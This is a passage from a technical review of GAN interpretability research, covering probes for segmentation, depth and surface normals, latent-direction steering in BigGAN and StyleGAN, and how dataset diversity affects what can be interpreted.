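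This explanation fits the other results less well. Missing detail should matter less at the finer stages, but neither the discrepancy nor the rewriting shrank there, and both tended to grow during training. If each stage only added detail that the previous image could not hold, the additions would be roughly at right angles to one another, and by Pythagoras the squares of the rewriting R could not add up to more than 1. Two steps with R = 0.8 would already give 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28, so later stages must have undone some of what earlier ones had put in the picture.

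CAT's consistency loss pulls the intermediate outputs towards the final one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}w_k\lVert h_k-h_K\rVert^2$$

Here h_k is the output before resizing, and the weights w_k are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The lower weights for early outputs leave room for the fact that many different pictures can share the same rough layout. Hyun and colleagues compared models trained with and without this consistency loss:

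| Average change with the consistency loss | Base (12 blocks) | Medium (24 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | −39% | −45% |
| Rewriting | −43% | −46% |
| Alignment | +46% | +66% |

The discrepancy should fall, because the loss penalises almost the same quantity. It fell only partially, so a discrepancy of 0.8 would drop to about 0.49 in the Base model and 0.44 in the Medium one. The improvement in the final images is more independent evidence. FID fell from 5.43 to 4.06 for Base after 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and from 2.34 to 1.93 for Medium after 40. However, making the consistency loss ten times stronger gave the Base model an FID of 4.45, so forcing the stages to agree too closely did some harm.

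These measurements don't cover the largest version, CAT-H, or apply directly to the original GAT, which uses noise instead of resizing and lets the discriminator compare all four outputs. GAT's example images appear to progress from rough structure to fine detail, but a series of separately plausible pictures might look the same.

### What an intermediate image can show

An intermediate image is a readout of the features at one depth. If it shows a recognisable dog, the features at that depth must contain enough information to draw one. But they may also contain information that the image does not show. Suppose a layer has two features, one for the dog's outline and one for its colour, and the readout uses only the outline. The intermediate image would be colourless, even though the layer already encodes the colour for later layers to use.

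The image reflects the combined effect of all blocks up to that depth, so it also does not show which of them affected it, and some may have contributed nothing. Later blocks may not keep what it shows. In StyleGAN2, GAT and CAT, each readout is added to a running sum and so enters the final image, but later contributions can cancel it.

How finished an intermediate image looks depends largely on the training objective. The discriminator made CAT's early images realistic, and the consistency loss made them resemble the final result. *Anycost GANs for Interactive Image Synthesis and Editing* (2021) trained smaller versions of a generator to preview edits quickly, and it also needed special training to keep these previews consistent with the full-quality image.

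To find out whether the later blocks build on an early image, researchers would have to change the early features and see whether the final image changes to match. If turning the dog around in the early image also turned it around in the final one, the early stage would have set the pose. Style mixing and Yang and colleagues' edits come close to this test, because they change the early layers' inputs and examine the final image. CAT's three measures only compare images from the same run, so even perfect scores would not rule out that the late blocks had recomputed the pose from w.

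## What can be read from intermediate features

The readouts that produce the intermediate images in GAT and CAT are built into the generator. Researchers can also train their own readout, called a probe, on labelled examples of a property such as depth. If the probe predicts the property well, the result could support any of three claims. The weakest is that the features contain enough information to recover the property. A stronger claim is that they encode it in a simple form, so that something like a weighted sum is enough to recover it. The strongest is that the generator uses the information to make the image.

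A large enough probe could almost certainly recover a property such as depth from a generator's intermediate features, since it could take in any later inputs such as the latent vector w, copy the remaining layers, produce the image and run a depth estimator on it. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, therefore ask how easily a probe can extract what an image shows.

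### Pixel labels from a weighted sum

Xu and Zheng tested PGGAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 on faces, bedrooms and churches. They enlarged the feature maps of all the internal layers to the size of the image and stacked them, which gives each pixel a list X of thousands of numbers. Their probe has one row of weights T⁽ᵏ⁾ for each class k, such as hair or nose, and picks the class with the highest score:

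$$S_k = T^{(k)}\cdot X$$

Suppose a pixel's features are (2, 1), the weights for hair are (1, 0) and those for skin are (0, 1.5). The scores are 2 for hair and 1.5 for skin, so the probe labels the pixel as hair.

The researchers trained a linear probe on 51,200 generated images labelled by a segmentation network and tested it on 10,000 others. They also trained two nonlinear probes, one of which passes each layer's features through three convolutional layers. The linear probe's score was within 3.5% of the nonlinear probes' scores on faces and within 8% on bedrooms and churches. When trained on only 16 labelled images of StyleGAN2's faces, the linear probe reached 88.1% of its score with the full training set.

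This is good evidence that the features encode such classes in a simple form, since a weighted sum fitted to 16 images is unlikely to learn what hair looks like from scratch. But the probe combines all the layers, so its score doesn't show how early the information appears. *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (2022) distinguishes this test from a stricter one, in which a single flat boundary must separate one class from all the others. Suppose sky, wall and grass pixels have the values −1, 0 and 1 on some feature x. A linear probe with the scores −x, 0.5 and x labels all three correctly, but no single threshold on x separates wall from both sky and grass.

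### Object labels for ImageNet

*BigDatasetGAN* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2022) trained a probe on BigGAN. One annotator outlined the main object in about five generated images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The probe is a small convolutional network that takes features from every BigGAN resolution, from 8×8 to 512×512. It is much more powerful than a weighted sum because it combines neighbouring positions and mixes coarse features with fine ones.

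The probe also receives the category label, so when the image shows a goldfish, it only has to separate the goldfish from the background. Its success is therefore evidence that BigGAN's features distinguish objects from backgrounds across many categories, but not that the category could be read from those features.

Li and colleagues scored the probe indirectly. They used it to label newly generated images, trained a separate segmentation network on these, and tested that network on about 8,300 photographs labelled by hand. The scores are mean intersection over union, in per cent:

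| Training images for the segmentation network | Object or background | 992 categories |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 generated images, labelled by hand | 66.3 | 17.8 |
| 100,000 generated images, labelled by the probe | 67.5 | 22.8 |
| New images throughout training, labelled by the probe | 69.5 | 24.6 |

The probe's labels were good enough to improve another network. But part of the improvement came from having far more images, so it is a poor measure of the probe's accuracy.

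### Object masks from BigBiGAN

In *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models* (2020), Voynov, Morozov and Babenko obtained masks without pixel labels. They used BigBiGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet photographs without their category labels, and looked for a latent direction that changes objects and backgrounds differently. The background-removal direction in BigGAN also changed the two differently, but a person had to find it by looking at images.

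Their automatic search assumes that a suitable shift h changes each pixel's colour by one of two fixed rules, A₁ and A₂. Each rule multiplies the three colour values by a 3×3 matrix and adds three constants, so the two rules have 2 × (9 + 3) = 24 numbers to fit. The error to minimise can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_h=\mathbb{E}_z\sum_{x,y}\min_{i\in\{1,2\}}\big\lVert A_i\big(G(z)_{x,y}\big)-G(z+h)_{x,y}\big\rVert$$

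Voynov and colleagues fitted the rules for 120 candidate directions from Voynov and Babenko's earlier method. They discarded the 30% with the largest errors, then chose the remaining direction whose two rules differed most. They compared the rules because a direction that brightens the whole image also has a low error, but its two rules are identical. In the chosen direction, one rule lightens pixels strongly and the other darkens them, and the lightened pixels form the object mask.

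A segmentation network trained on generated images and their masks reached an IoU of 0.683 on photographs of birds, compared with 0.555 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The score rose to 0.710 when the training images were generated from codes close to those of real bird photographs.

BigBiGAN's masks were much rougher than these scores suggest. On 100,000 generated images, their agreement with the masks of a segmentation network trained on human labels was only 0.412. Voynov and colleagues attribute this to noise in the generated data. When they trained on the same images with the segmentation network's masks instead, the IoU changed little on two of three sets of photographs (from 0.684 to 0.674 and from 0.511 to 0.525) but rose from 0.464 to 0.559 on the third.

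This method changes the latent code instead of probing features, so it shows that the generator itself responds differently in the two regions. The result also shows that a GAN can learn this distinction without category labels.

### Depth, surface normals and albedo

Objects and backgrounds often differ in colour and texture, so separating them may not require a representation of space. Depth and surface normals (the directions surfaces face) are more demanding. Researchers have also looked for albedo, the colour of a surface apart from its lighting, and shading, the effect of the light. Maps of such properties are called intrinsic images.

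Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, found that a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms could draw these maps itself. For each property c they looked for one offset d_c in W+ such that

$$G(w^{+}+d_c)\approx P_c\big(G(w^{+})\big)$$

P_c is an existing network that estimates the property from an image. The same offset applies to every bedroom, and the generator's weights don't change. A search took less than two minutes and usually used about 2,000 generated scenes, though 200 were often enough.

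StyleGAN's depth maps had an average error of 0.1019 when measured against those of ZoeDepth, an existing depth network. Four other depth networks, measured against the same standard, had errors between 0.1237 and 0.1390. StyleGAN's offset had been fitted to ZoeDepth's output, so its lower error doesn't mean it was more accurate. On surface normals, StyleGAN did worse than the other networks, with an error of 0.0834 against about 0.05.

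Two other results are harder to explain as copying. In theory, albedo multiplied by shading gives the original image. Bhattad and colleagues searched for the albedo and shading offsets separately, yet in their examples the product of the resulting maps was closer to the image than the product of the maps that guided the search. They also relit 214 scenes in 16 ways, which should leave the normals unchanged. The normals from existing networks shifted by about 8 degrees on average, while StyleGAN's shifted less.

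A control search for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of the image failed. This shows that an offset can't make StyleGAN do just anything, but the control is fairly easy to pass, because a style scales a feature channel by the same amount at every position and so is poorly suited to moving things around. An arbitrary recolouring of surfaces would have been a tougher control.

#### Small changes to the weights

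Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended the search to more generators. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$o = Wa + W_uW_l\,a$$

Here a is the layer's input and o is its output. The product usually had rank 8, so it is a slightly larger version of the low-rank edits used to rewrite rules. In the GANs, Du and colleagues applied it to the layers that turn w into styles, which increased the number of parameters by 0.57% in StyleGAN2 and 0.29% in StyleGAN-XL. They trained a separate set of additions for each property, again using the output of existing networks as both the training target and the standard for evaluation.

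| Generator | Training images | Error of normals | Depth within a factor of 1.25 | Albedo error | Shading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN (not a pure GAN) | Faces | 19.97° | 62.33% | 0.0345 | 0.0106 |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 16.93° | 90.74% | 0.0283 | 0.0110 |
| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 15.28° | 93.87% | 0.0287 | 0.0125 |
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 13.94° | 66.88% | 0.0270 | 0.0074 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 24.09° | 38.38% | 0.1065 | 0.0119 |

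The clear failure was StyleGAN-XL on ImageNet. Its normals and depth maps showed basic shapes without accurate detail, and Du and colleagues judged that none of the four properties could be recovered. They blame the poor quality of the generated images. FID doesn't support this explanation, since StyleGAN-XL's scores are similar on ImageNet (2.30) and faces (2.19). But Hyun and colleagues point out that StyleGAN-XL's discriminator uses networks pretrained on ImageNet, which lowers FID more than image quality warrants. The shading error was lower on ImageNet than on faces, even though the ImageNet shading maps were visibly wrong, so it is not a reliable measure of success.

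#### An untrained network, and the link with image quality

To check that the additions weren't producing the normals by themselves, Du and colleagues trained them on a network with random weights, which failed to produce usable surface normals. This control used Stable Diffusion's network, so it provides only indirect evidence about GANs. A random network also can't draw a coherent picture, so its failure shows that the method depends on trained weights, but not that those weights already represented surface normals.

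Du and colleagues also claim that better generators encode these properties more accurately. Their evidence from GANs comes from the three face models, whose FIDs improve from 9.6 for VQGAN to 3.62 for StyleGAN2 and 2.19 for StyleGAN-XL. Normals and depth improved in the same order, but albedo was slightly worse in StyleGAN-XL than in StyleGAN2, and shading followed the reverse order, with VQGAN best. Two unrelated rankings of three models would match completely one time in six, and these models also differ in design. A better-controlled comparison of three versions of Stable Diffusion did show normals improving along with the images. The link is plausible for GANs but largely untested.

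### The discriminator's features in GAT

The discriminator takes in images, so researchers can compare its features directly with those of other vision networks. In GAT, Hyun and colleagues did this with DINOv2, a network that learned general-purpose features from photographs without labels. They also trained the discriminator to make its features more like DINOv2's. For each real photograph, training increases

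$$A=\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i}\text{sim}\big(P(h_i),\,\hat h_i\big)$$

The sum covers N image patches and one token that summarises the whole image. For each, h_i is the feature vector from the discriminator's last layer, and ĥ_i is DINOv2's. The projector P is a small trained network that maps one to the other, and sim is a similarity measure such as cosine similarity. The generator has no such target and benefits only through the discriminator's outputs.

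The effect on FID was large. These scores come from 5,000 generated images, which gives higher values than the usual 50,000:

| Model | Epochs | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT-S | 10 | 51.43 | 30.09 |
| GAT-S | 20 | 38.99 | 22.08 |
| GAT-B | 10 | 35.67 | 23.07 |

This is unlikely to be due to chance, because three more runs of GAT-S with alignment scored between 28.9 and 31.2 after 10 epochs. When Hyun and colleagues removed the alignment from a trained GAT-B and continued training, FID rose from 15.6 to 17.7. They suggest that the discriminator was gradually losing the features it had learned, although FID alone can't confirm this.

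Two studies make it less likely that the gain comes from a resemblance between DINOv2 and the classifier used for FID. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a discriminator working on DINOv2 features lowered an image generator's distance from real images, measured in the FID classifier's features, from 6.43 to 2.14. A discriminator working on the classifier's own features lowered it only to 5.68. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) applied DINOv2 alignment directly to one-step generators, and the distances measured with two other vision networks, CLIP and SigLIP, improved by 18–20%. DINOv2 features therefore seem useful for more than improving one score.

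Hyun and colleagues also measured alignment with CKNNA, which needs no projector. CKNNA compares which images are nearest neighbours in two sets of features (*Representation Conditioning for Generation*, 2026). The score rises if, for example, a photograph of a spaniel is closest to the same few photographs in both networks.

The discriminator's features aligned more closely with DINOv2's on generated images than on real ones, even though the alignment training used only real images. Hyun and colleagues suggest that generated images tend to fall where the discriminator's features are most reliable, so it can give the generator useful guidance there. A simpler explanation may be that generated images are more typical of their categories than photographs are, which might make any two good vision networks agree more about which images are alike. Comparing generated images with equally typical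 photographs would help distinguish the two explanations.

Hyun and colleagues trained the discriminator to have DINOv2-like features, so these results do not show that adversarial training discovers such features by itself. If anything, the large gain suggests that ordinary adversarial training had not produced equally useful features.

### What a probe can learn by itself

GAT's projector P has three layers and 2,048 hidden units, so it could produce a good match with DINOv2 even if the discriminator's own features were quite different. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* illustrates this problem with a comparison of three target networks. The easiest to match, with a final cosine of 0.97, improved the generator least, while DINOv2 reached 0.55 and improved it most. When the projector can match the target almost perfectly, the generator's features don't need to change much.

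The same objection applies to probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied it in a language model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word had a random but fixed label. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

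| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a way to check this.

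Depth and normals need a version for numerical errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the correct answers among the examples, trains the probe again, and computes

$$\text{PER}=1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}$$

Comparing a probe's error with its error after shuffling would be particularly useful for faces, because aligned faces have similar shapes and a probe that always predicts the average face may do fairly well. Suppose a probe for surface normals has an error of 15° on faces and 20° after shuffling, an error reduction of 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. If another probe has an error of 15° on bedrooms and 30° after shuffling, its reduction is 0.5, and it has extracted more about the individual images. The swapped halves and the untrained network don't test whether a probe is only predicting the average.

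One weakness of control tasks is that a high score can reflect the features as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe got 74.48% of random word labels right, even though other evidence suggested that it was learning little by itself. Each random label depends only on the word's identity, which the language model's features encode.

Another answer is to use a probe too small to learn much. This favours Xu and Zheng's weighted sum and Bhattad and colleagues' single offset over Li and colleagues' convolutional network. But a small probe can miss information present in a more complicated form. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports features in CLIP and DINOv2 that linear methods fail to find. In Du and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion, a linear probe's error for normals stayed between 28° and 29° as the number of labelled images rose from 250 to 16,000, while LoRA's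 error fell from 27.7° to 20.3° with 4,000 images. Du and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across layers, which their linear probes examined one at a time.

### Does the generator use what a probe finds?

Even a perfectly selective probe can't show whether a generator uses the information the probe finds. That requires an intervention, such as the unit ablations in church scenes. The BigBiGAN shift and the StyleGAN offsets are also interventions, and they show that the layers can respond differently to objects and backgrounds, or to near and far surfaces. But a StyleGAN with the depth offset generates a depth map, which it never does in normal operation, and it may not rely on the same information when it generates a bedroom. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how generators use these properties.

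A more direct test would edit the features of a single layer to change the decoded depth of one object, such as a lamp, without changing the latent code. If the generator uses depth, the lamp should become smaller as it moves back, and nearer furniture should start to cover it. If the decoded depth changes but the picture stays the same, the generator was probably not using the information decoded by the probe.

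## How dataset diversity affects what can be understood

Du and colleagues could recover surface normals from a StyleGAN-XL trained on faces, but not from one trained on ImageNet. This fits a broader worry that the clean directions, channels and units that researchers have found in GANs may be a product of narrow training data.

Generators trained on aligned face photographs are easier to interpret. The mouth is always in nearly the same place, so a "smile" direction only has to reshape one region, and it applies to every image because they all show faces. ImageNet also contains teapots, volcanoes and fire engines. A smile direction does not apply to these objects, and they may appear anywhere in the picture. Making an image bluer could mean nightfall in a landscape and a different coat of paint on a car. Fewer properties apply to every image, and the generator may need different internal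 features for different categories.

Whether interpretability methods work on diverse data matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because interpretability is one way to check what a system has learned. StyleGAN is an attractive test case because it was easier to interpret than earlier generators without producing worse images, and its separate noise inputs keep incidental details apart from the properties people care about. But StyleGAN is often trained on faces, and the set of possible faces is tiny compared with the set of images that could appear in ImageNet. Methods that work only on narrow data would be of little use for systems that must handle almost any input.

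A dataset can be diverse because one property varies a lot, such as the camera's distance from a dog, or because it contains many kinds of object. Varied distances might make zoom easier to control, but varied objects might make it harder to find a latent direction that has the same effect on all of them.

### Steering BigGAN

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, studied how variation in a property affects control over it. They looked for latent directions that imitate simple image edits: shifting the picture, zooming, rotating and changing colour. They needed no labels, because a computer can apply these edits to any generated image. For each edit they trained one direction n, shared by all of BigGAN's 1,000 categories, on 20,000 random codes:

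1. Generate an image G(z).
2. Edit it directly, for example by enlarging its central part.
3. Move the code by αn and generate a second image.
4. Adjust n to make the second image more like the edited one.

In symbols, the best direction is

$$n^*=\arg\min_n\;\mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(G(z+\alpha n),\,\text{edit}(G(z),\alpha)\big)\big]$$

The loss 𝓛 is the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two images. Using LPIPS instead gave similar results. For zoom, α is the logarithm of the zoom factor, so adding steps multiplies the zoom factors. Zooming by 2 takes a step of 0.69, and zooming by 4, or by 2 twice, takes a step of 1.39.

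Shifting a picture down leaves an empty strip at the top. The loss excludes such strips, so it doesn't specify what BigGAN should generate there. Shifting a daisy down produced sky above it, and shifting it up produced grass below. The direction therefore does more than move pixels, since the new parts of the image fit the old ones.

#### Where steering stops

All the edits had limits. A Persian cat stopped growing at a certain size however far the code moved, and zooming out eventually made the picture unrealistic. No step size rotated a pizza. Jahanian and colleagues measured position and size with an object detector. The main object is normally near the middle of the picture, and steering could move its most common position to between 0.3 and 0.7 of the width or height. FID rose sharply for vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels and worsened for zooms beyond a factor of 8.

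The same direction also had different effects on different categories. A "redness" direction recoloured jellyfish but left goldfinches yellow. Another colour direction turned red sports cars blue but had little effect on fire engines. Making the image brighter turned an erupting volcano into a dormant one, but only changed the Alps from night to day. LPIPS distances for 200 images per category confirmed that the first category in each pair changed more (p < 0.001 in all three comparisons). The researchers suspected that the training photographs caused these differences, since nearly all fire engines are red and sports cars come in many colours.

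Three chosen pairs can't establish this, so they also compared 100 randomly chosen categories for each property. For category k, they measured how far apart a large step in each direction moved the average value of the property:

$$\Delta\mu_k=\mu_k(+\alpha^*)-\mu_k(-\alpha^*)$$

They then correlated this range with the standard deviation of the property in the category's training photographs. Laptops, which appear at many sizes in ImageNet, had a wide range for zoom, and robins had a narrow one. The table shows each correlation with its square in brackets, which is the share of the variation between categories that a straight-line relation accounts for.

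| Property | Straight walk | Curved walk |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 (35%) | 0.49 (24%) |
| Horizontal position | 0.28 (8%) | 0.49 (24%) |
| Vertical position | 0.39 (15%) | 0.55 (30%) |
| Size | 0.37 (14%) | 0.60 (36%) |

All the correlations are positive and statistically significant (p < 0.001). But variation in the training photographs accounts for at most about a third of the differences between categories, and it accounts for very little of the differences in horizontal position under a straight walk.

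The correlation for size may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers measured size as the share of the picture that the object fills. If the same zoom doubles this share for every category, an object that fills 10% of the picture gains 10 percentage points and one that fills 30% gains 30. The sizes of large objects would probably also vary by more percentage points across the training photographs. A correlation could therefore appear even if BigGAN could zoom equally well on every category.

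#### Straight and curved walks

The limits might come from the straight path rather than the data. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) notes that a straight path can lead to very improbable codes. If a code z has 128 numbers, its length is nearly always close to √128 = 11.3. A step of 10 at right angles to z produces a code of length √(128 + 100) = 15.1, which random codes practically never have.

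The curved walk helps test whether excessive code length causes these limits. In this walk, a small neural network moves the code by one fixed step and then rescales its length, repeating the process for larger edits. Jahanian and colleagues found similar trends with this walk, so code length can't be the whole reason for the limits. The curved walk came closer to the requested edits, but its images looked less realistic.

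They had first considered a simpler design, in which a network F chooses a direction from z and the edit takes one step of any size along it. They give a proof that F would end up ignoring z. Two steps of size α must have the same effect as one of size 2α, so with z₁ = z + αF(z),

$$z+2\alpha F(z)=z+\alpha F(z)+\alpha F(z_1)\quad\Rightarrow\quad F(z)=F(z_1)$$

This proves less than they claim. The direction must stay the same along any one path, but different starting images could still have different directions. For example, F could depend on a coordinate of z that the walk never changes. In practice, their network learned to ignore z, which is better evidence that a single direction was adequate.

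#### Other generators and wider training data

Steering StyleGAN in W produced green faces, which were absent from its training photographs, and left the rest of the picture unchanged. In BigGAN, a change of colour often changed the content too, as with the volcano. Zooming and shifting worked less well in StyleGAN and did not preserve the exact shape of objects. PGGAN's face generator was harder to steer. Its colour edits were weaker even after training on 60,000 samples, compared with 2,000 for StyleGAN, and zooming also changed the lighting. PGGAN and StyleGAN were both trained on faces here, so the differences between them probably have more to do with architecture than with dataset diversity.

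The most direct test of the role of data was to change the data. Jahanian and colleagues trained a small convolutional GAN on handwritten digits, once with the original images and once with copies that they had also shifted, zoomed or rotated. In a third version, they used the altered copies and trained the generator and the direction together:

$$G^*,n^*=\arg\min_{G,n}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}\big)$$

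The first term is the steering error, and the second is the usual adversarial loss. Training with the extra copies made the edits more accurate and kept the digits intact, whereas without them large steps broke the digits up or turned one digit into another. Joint training reduced the error further. Because this experiment changed the training data directly, it is stronger causal evidence than the correlations across ImageNet categories.

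This result comes from very narrow data, images of digits. In the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, all three versions failed to produce realistic edits, and joint training did worst. The digit results show that more variation in a property can make it easier to steer. The CIFAR-10 failure suggests that adding many kinds of object may cancel this benefit, although the small GAN may have been too weak for photographs.

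GANSpace gives another example of a direction that is missing with narrow data but present with more diverse data. Härkönen and colleagues found no component in StyleGAN2 that moved the face sideways or up and down, and attributed this to the careful alignment of the training photographs. BigGAN, whose training photographs are not aligned, did have such a component.

### Do directions carry over between categories?

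A direction for the whole of BigGAN should do roughly the same thing to a dog and to a teapot. Härkönen and colleagues reported that the principal components for one category were identical to those for another in all the cases they tested. This sounds like a discovery about what BigGAN has learned, but it follows from where they ran PCA. The first linear layer computes

$$y=Az+Bc+b$$

where c is the class embedding and A, B and b are trained weights. For a fixed category, Bc is a constant, and PCA subtracts constants when it centres the data. The components depend only on A, so they have to be the same for every category.

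Components computed for one category may affect images of another differently, because the later layers also receive the class embedding. Härkönen and colleagues applied components they had computed for huskies to other categories. The first component moved the object and the seventh zoomed in every category they tested. Some later components changed meaning between categories. For example, one that made the picture bluer suggested winter in some categories and night in others. The evidence is a set of example images, with no score for how often the transfer worked.

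Transfer between categories was less certain in advance for LatentCLR, which compares features from a deeper layer. Yüksel and colleagues trained its directions on a single category, the bulbul, and applied them to others. The directions zoomed in on a trench coat, rotated a goose, changed the contrast of a volcano, added greenery to a castle and removed the background behind a teapot. One direction that made the bulbul sit on a branch also made a bulldog sit or stand, depending on the sign of the step. BigGAN may have a representation of sitting that covers both animals, but a direction that changes how upright the body is could have produced the same pictures.

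Training on other categories revealed more specialised directions. One showed or hid a husky's tongue, another added lettuce to a cheeseburger, and another changed the time of day around a barn. The lettuce direction probably has no meaningful equivalent for volcanoes. The examples suggest that BigGAN's categories share directions for the camera, colour and background, while directions for the parts of an object apply to fewer categories.

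The transfers reported by Yüksel and colleagues do not show how many directions the categories share. The team judged the transfers by eye, limited its user study to the bulbul, and did not count the directions that failed to transfer. The steering experiments by Jahanian and colleagues provide some numbers, because they applied the same direction to every category. But they tested shifts, zooms and colour changes chosen in advance, which make sense for almost any photograph. Nobody has measured transfer in the same way for a property such as sitting.

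### StyleGAN-XL on ImageNet

StyleGAN initially performed poorly on ImageNet. StyleGAN2 reached an FID of 49.20 at 256×256 pixels, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN. Some researchers suspected that the design that made StyleGAN controllable also made it too restrictive for diverse data. Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022), in *StyleGAN-XL*, concluded that the main problem was the training method. They built on StyleGAN3, gave the discriminators features from pretrained image classifiers, and trained the network in stages from low to high resolution. Their model reached an FID of 2.30.

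Two design changes in StyleGAN-XL, which was trained on ImageNet, affect what there is to interpret. The first reduced the input vector z from 512 numbers to 64, partly because an earlier study had estimated that ImageNet's images have only about 40 independent dimensions. The intermediate vector w stayed at 512. The second change was to start from class embeddings taken from a pretrained classifier, because an early version produced nearly the same image every time for a given category. That version's recall, the share of the variety in real images that a generator covers, was 0.004. In such a generator z has almost no effect, so there would be few useful directions to find within a category. The pretrained embeddings raised recall to 0.15 in a short training run, and the finished model reached 0.53 at 256×256 pixels.

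#### Inversion

The clearest numbers on StyleGAN-XL's latent space concern inversion. Sauer and colleagues tried to reconstruct 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the generator had not been trained on. They searched for a single w for each photograph, starting from an average code for the categories that a classifier thought likely. For BigGAN they searched in Z. Sauer and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for StyleGAN-XL* (2022) gives these results:

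| | Mean squared error (lower is better) | Structural similarity (higher is better) | FID between photographs and reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.10 | 0.26 | 47.48 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.06 | 0.33 | 21.73 |

StyleGAN-XL did better on every measure, but its mean squared error of 0.06 still means a typical colour value was wrong by about a quarter of the full range. The comparison also favours StyleGAN-XL, because a w has 512 adjustable numbers, far more than BigGAN's z. The results show that W covers ImageNet photographs better than BigGAN's Z does, but many photographs still have no close match in W.

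Sauer and colleagues got almost exact reconstructions by adding a step called pivotal tuning, which adjusts the generator's weights around the code found by the search. It worked even for images unlike those in ImageNet. The reconstructions are useful for editing but are weak evidence about the original generator, which could not produce those images until its weights were changed.

#### Edits and mixtures

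The evidence on editing consists of pictures. Sauer and colleagues inverted a photograph and applied a GANSpace direction to it. They also moved objects sideways by shifting StyleGAN3's input pattern, which needs no latent direction. They used a text-guided method that works on style channels to make animals smile, remove stripes and enlarge eyes.

Style mixing worked for images from the same or similar categories, and to some extent for distant ones. It worked best when the objects were in similar positions, as they are in aligned face photographs. Sauer and colleagues describe the published mixtures as curated, so they show what is possible but not how often it works. Even so, the narrow-data objection predicts this difference between near and distant categories. The later layers can apply one animal's fur to another's body when both have the same pose, but the parts of two very different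 objects may not correspond.

#### Is the architecture or the data to blame?

Sauer and colleagues say plainly that StyleGAN-XL is harder to edit than StyleGAN2, and that good edits in W are noticeably easier in the older model. It would be natural to blame ImageNet. But they say the same of StyleGAN3, and their generator uses StyleGAN3's layers. The comparison with StyleGAN2 changes the architecture and the data at the same time:

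| | Trained on faces | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Good edits in W and S | Poor images (FID 49.20) |
| StyleGAN3 layers | Harder to edit in W, better in S | Harder to edit in W, better in S |

Architecture matters, since W became more entangled in the StyleGAN3 face generator even though both face generators were trained on the same photographs. The two generators with StyleGAN3 layers have the same pattern on both datasets, so the difficulty of editing StyleGAN-XL is not in itself evidence that dataset diversity did any harm. Diversity may have made editing harder still, but Sauer and colleagues did not score edits on the two datasets with a common test. They mention that their training method also works with StyleGAN2's layers, so an ImageNet generator built that way would fill the gap in the table.

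Two earlier results come closer to isolating the effect of the data. In Alaluf and colleagues' tests of StyleGAN3, W was barely more entangled for unaligned faces than for aligned ones, so alignment alone does not seem to explain why directions in W work on faces. In Du and colleagues' tests of surface normals, switching from faces to ImageNet made a larger difference, but some of it could come from the network that supplied the reference normals, which may be less reliable on ImageNet's objects.

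Image quality complicates comparisons between narrow and diverse datasets. StyleGAN-XL reached an FID of 2.02 on aligned faces at 1024×1024 pixels, but people in the ImageNet version often looked wrong. Sauer and colleagues attributed this mainly to the unaligned and unstructured photographs. A "smile" direction could fail on these images because the generator has not learned to draw a convincing mouth, even if its latent space is well organised.

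Street scenes are an intermediate case, with one type of setting but cars and trees in many places. *Urban-StyleGAN* (2023) uses a generator with separate latent vectors for different classes of object. Running PCA in its S space produced more useful directions than applying GANSpace to an ordinary StyleGAN2. One direction added cars on one side of the picture, and another added trees and removed bushes, which the model groups together as "vegetation". The example images suggest that building some structure into the generator can make up for less orderly data, but the comparison changes both the generator and the space searched, so it can't separate their effects.

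### Text and latent code in GigaGAN

GigaGAN, from 2023, is a much harder test because its prompts can describe almost anything. According to *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, its training images came from two web collections, LAION2B-en and COYO-700M, which together hold billions of captioned images. The researchers kept only images that were large enough, had no watermark, matched their captions well and scored highly on a model of visual appeal. Training used 0.98 billion images, counting repeats. The filtering made the data somewhat tidier than the web as a whole, but they were still far more varied than ImageNet.

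#### How the prompt and z share control

The prompt and the latent code z, which has 128 numbers, affect the image as follows:

1. CLIP turns the prompt into 77 vectors, and a few extra attention layers adapt them.
2. One of these vectors, t_global, summarises the whole prompt. The mapping network combines it with z to produce w = M(z, t_global).
3. In each convolutional layer, w scales the feature channels, as in StyleGAN2, and also chooses a mixture of filters.
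4. In each block, every position in the image also draws on the vectors for the individual words, through a mechanism called cross-attention.

The text therefore affects the image through both w and cross-attention, while z affects it only through w. Changing the prompt while keeping z fixed also changes w.

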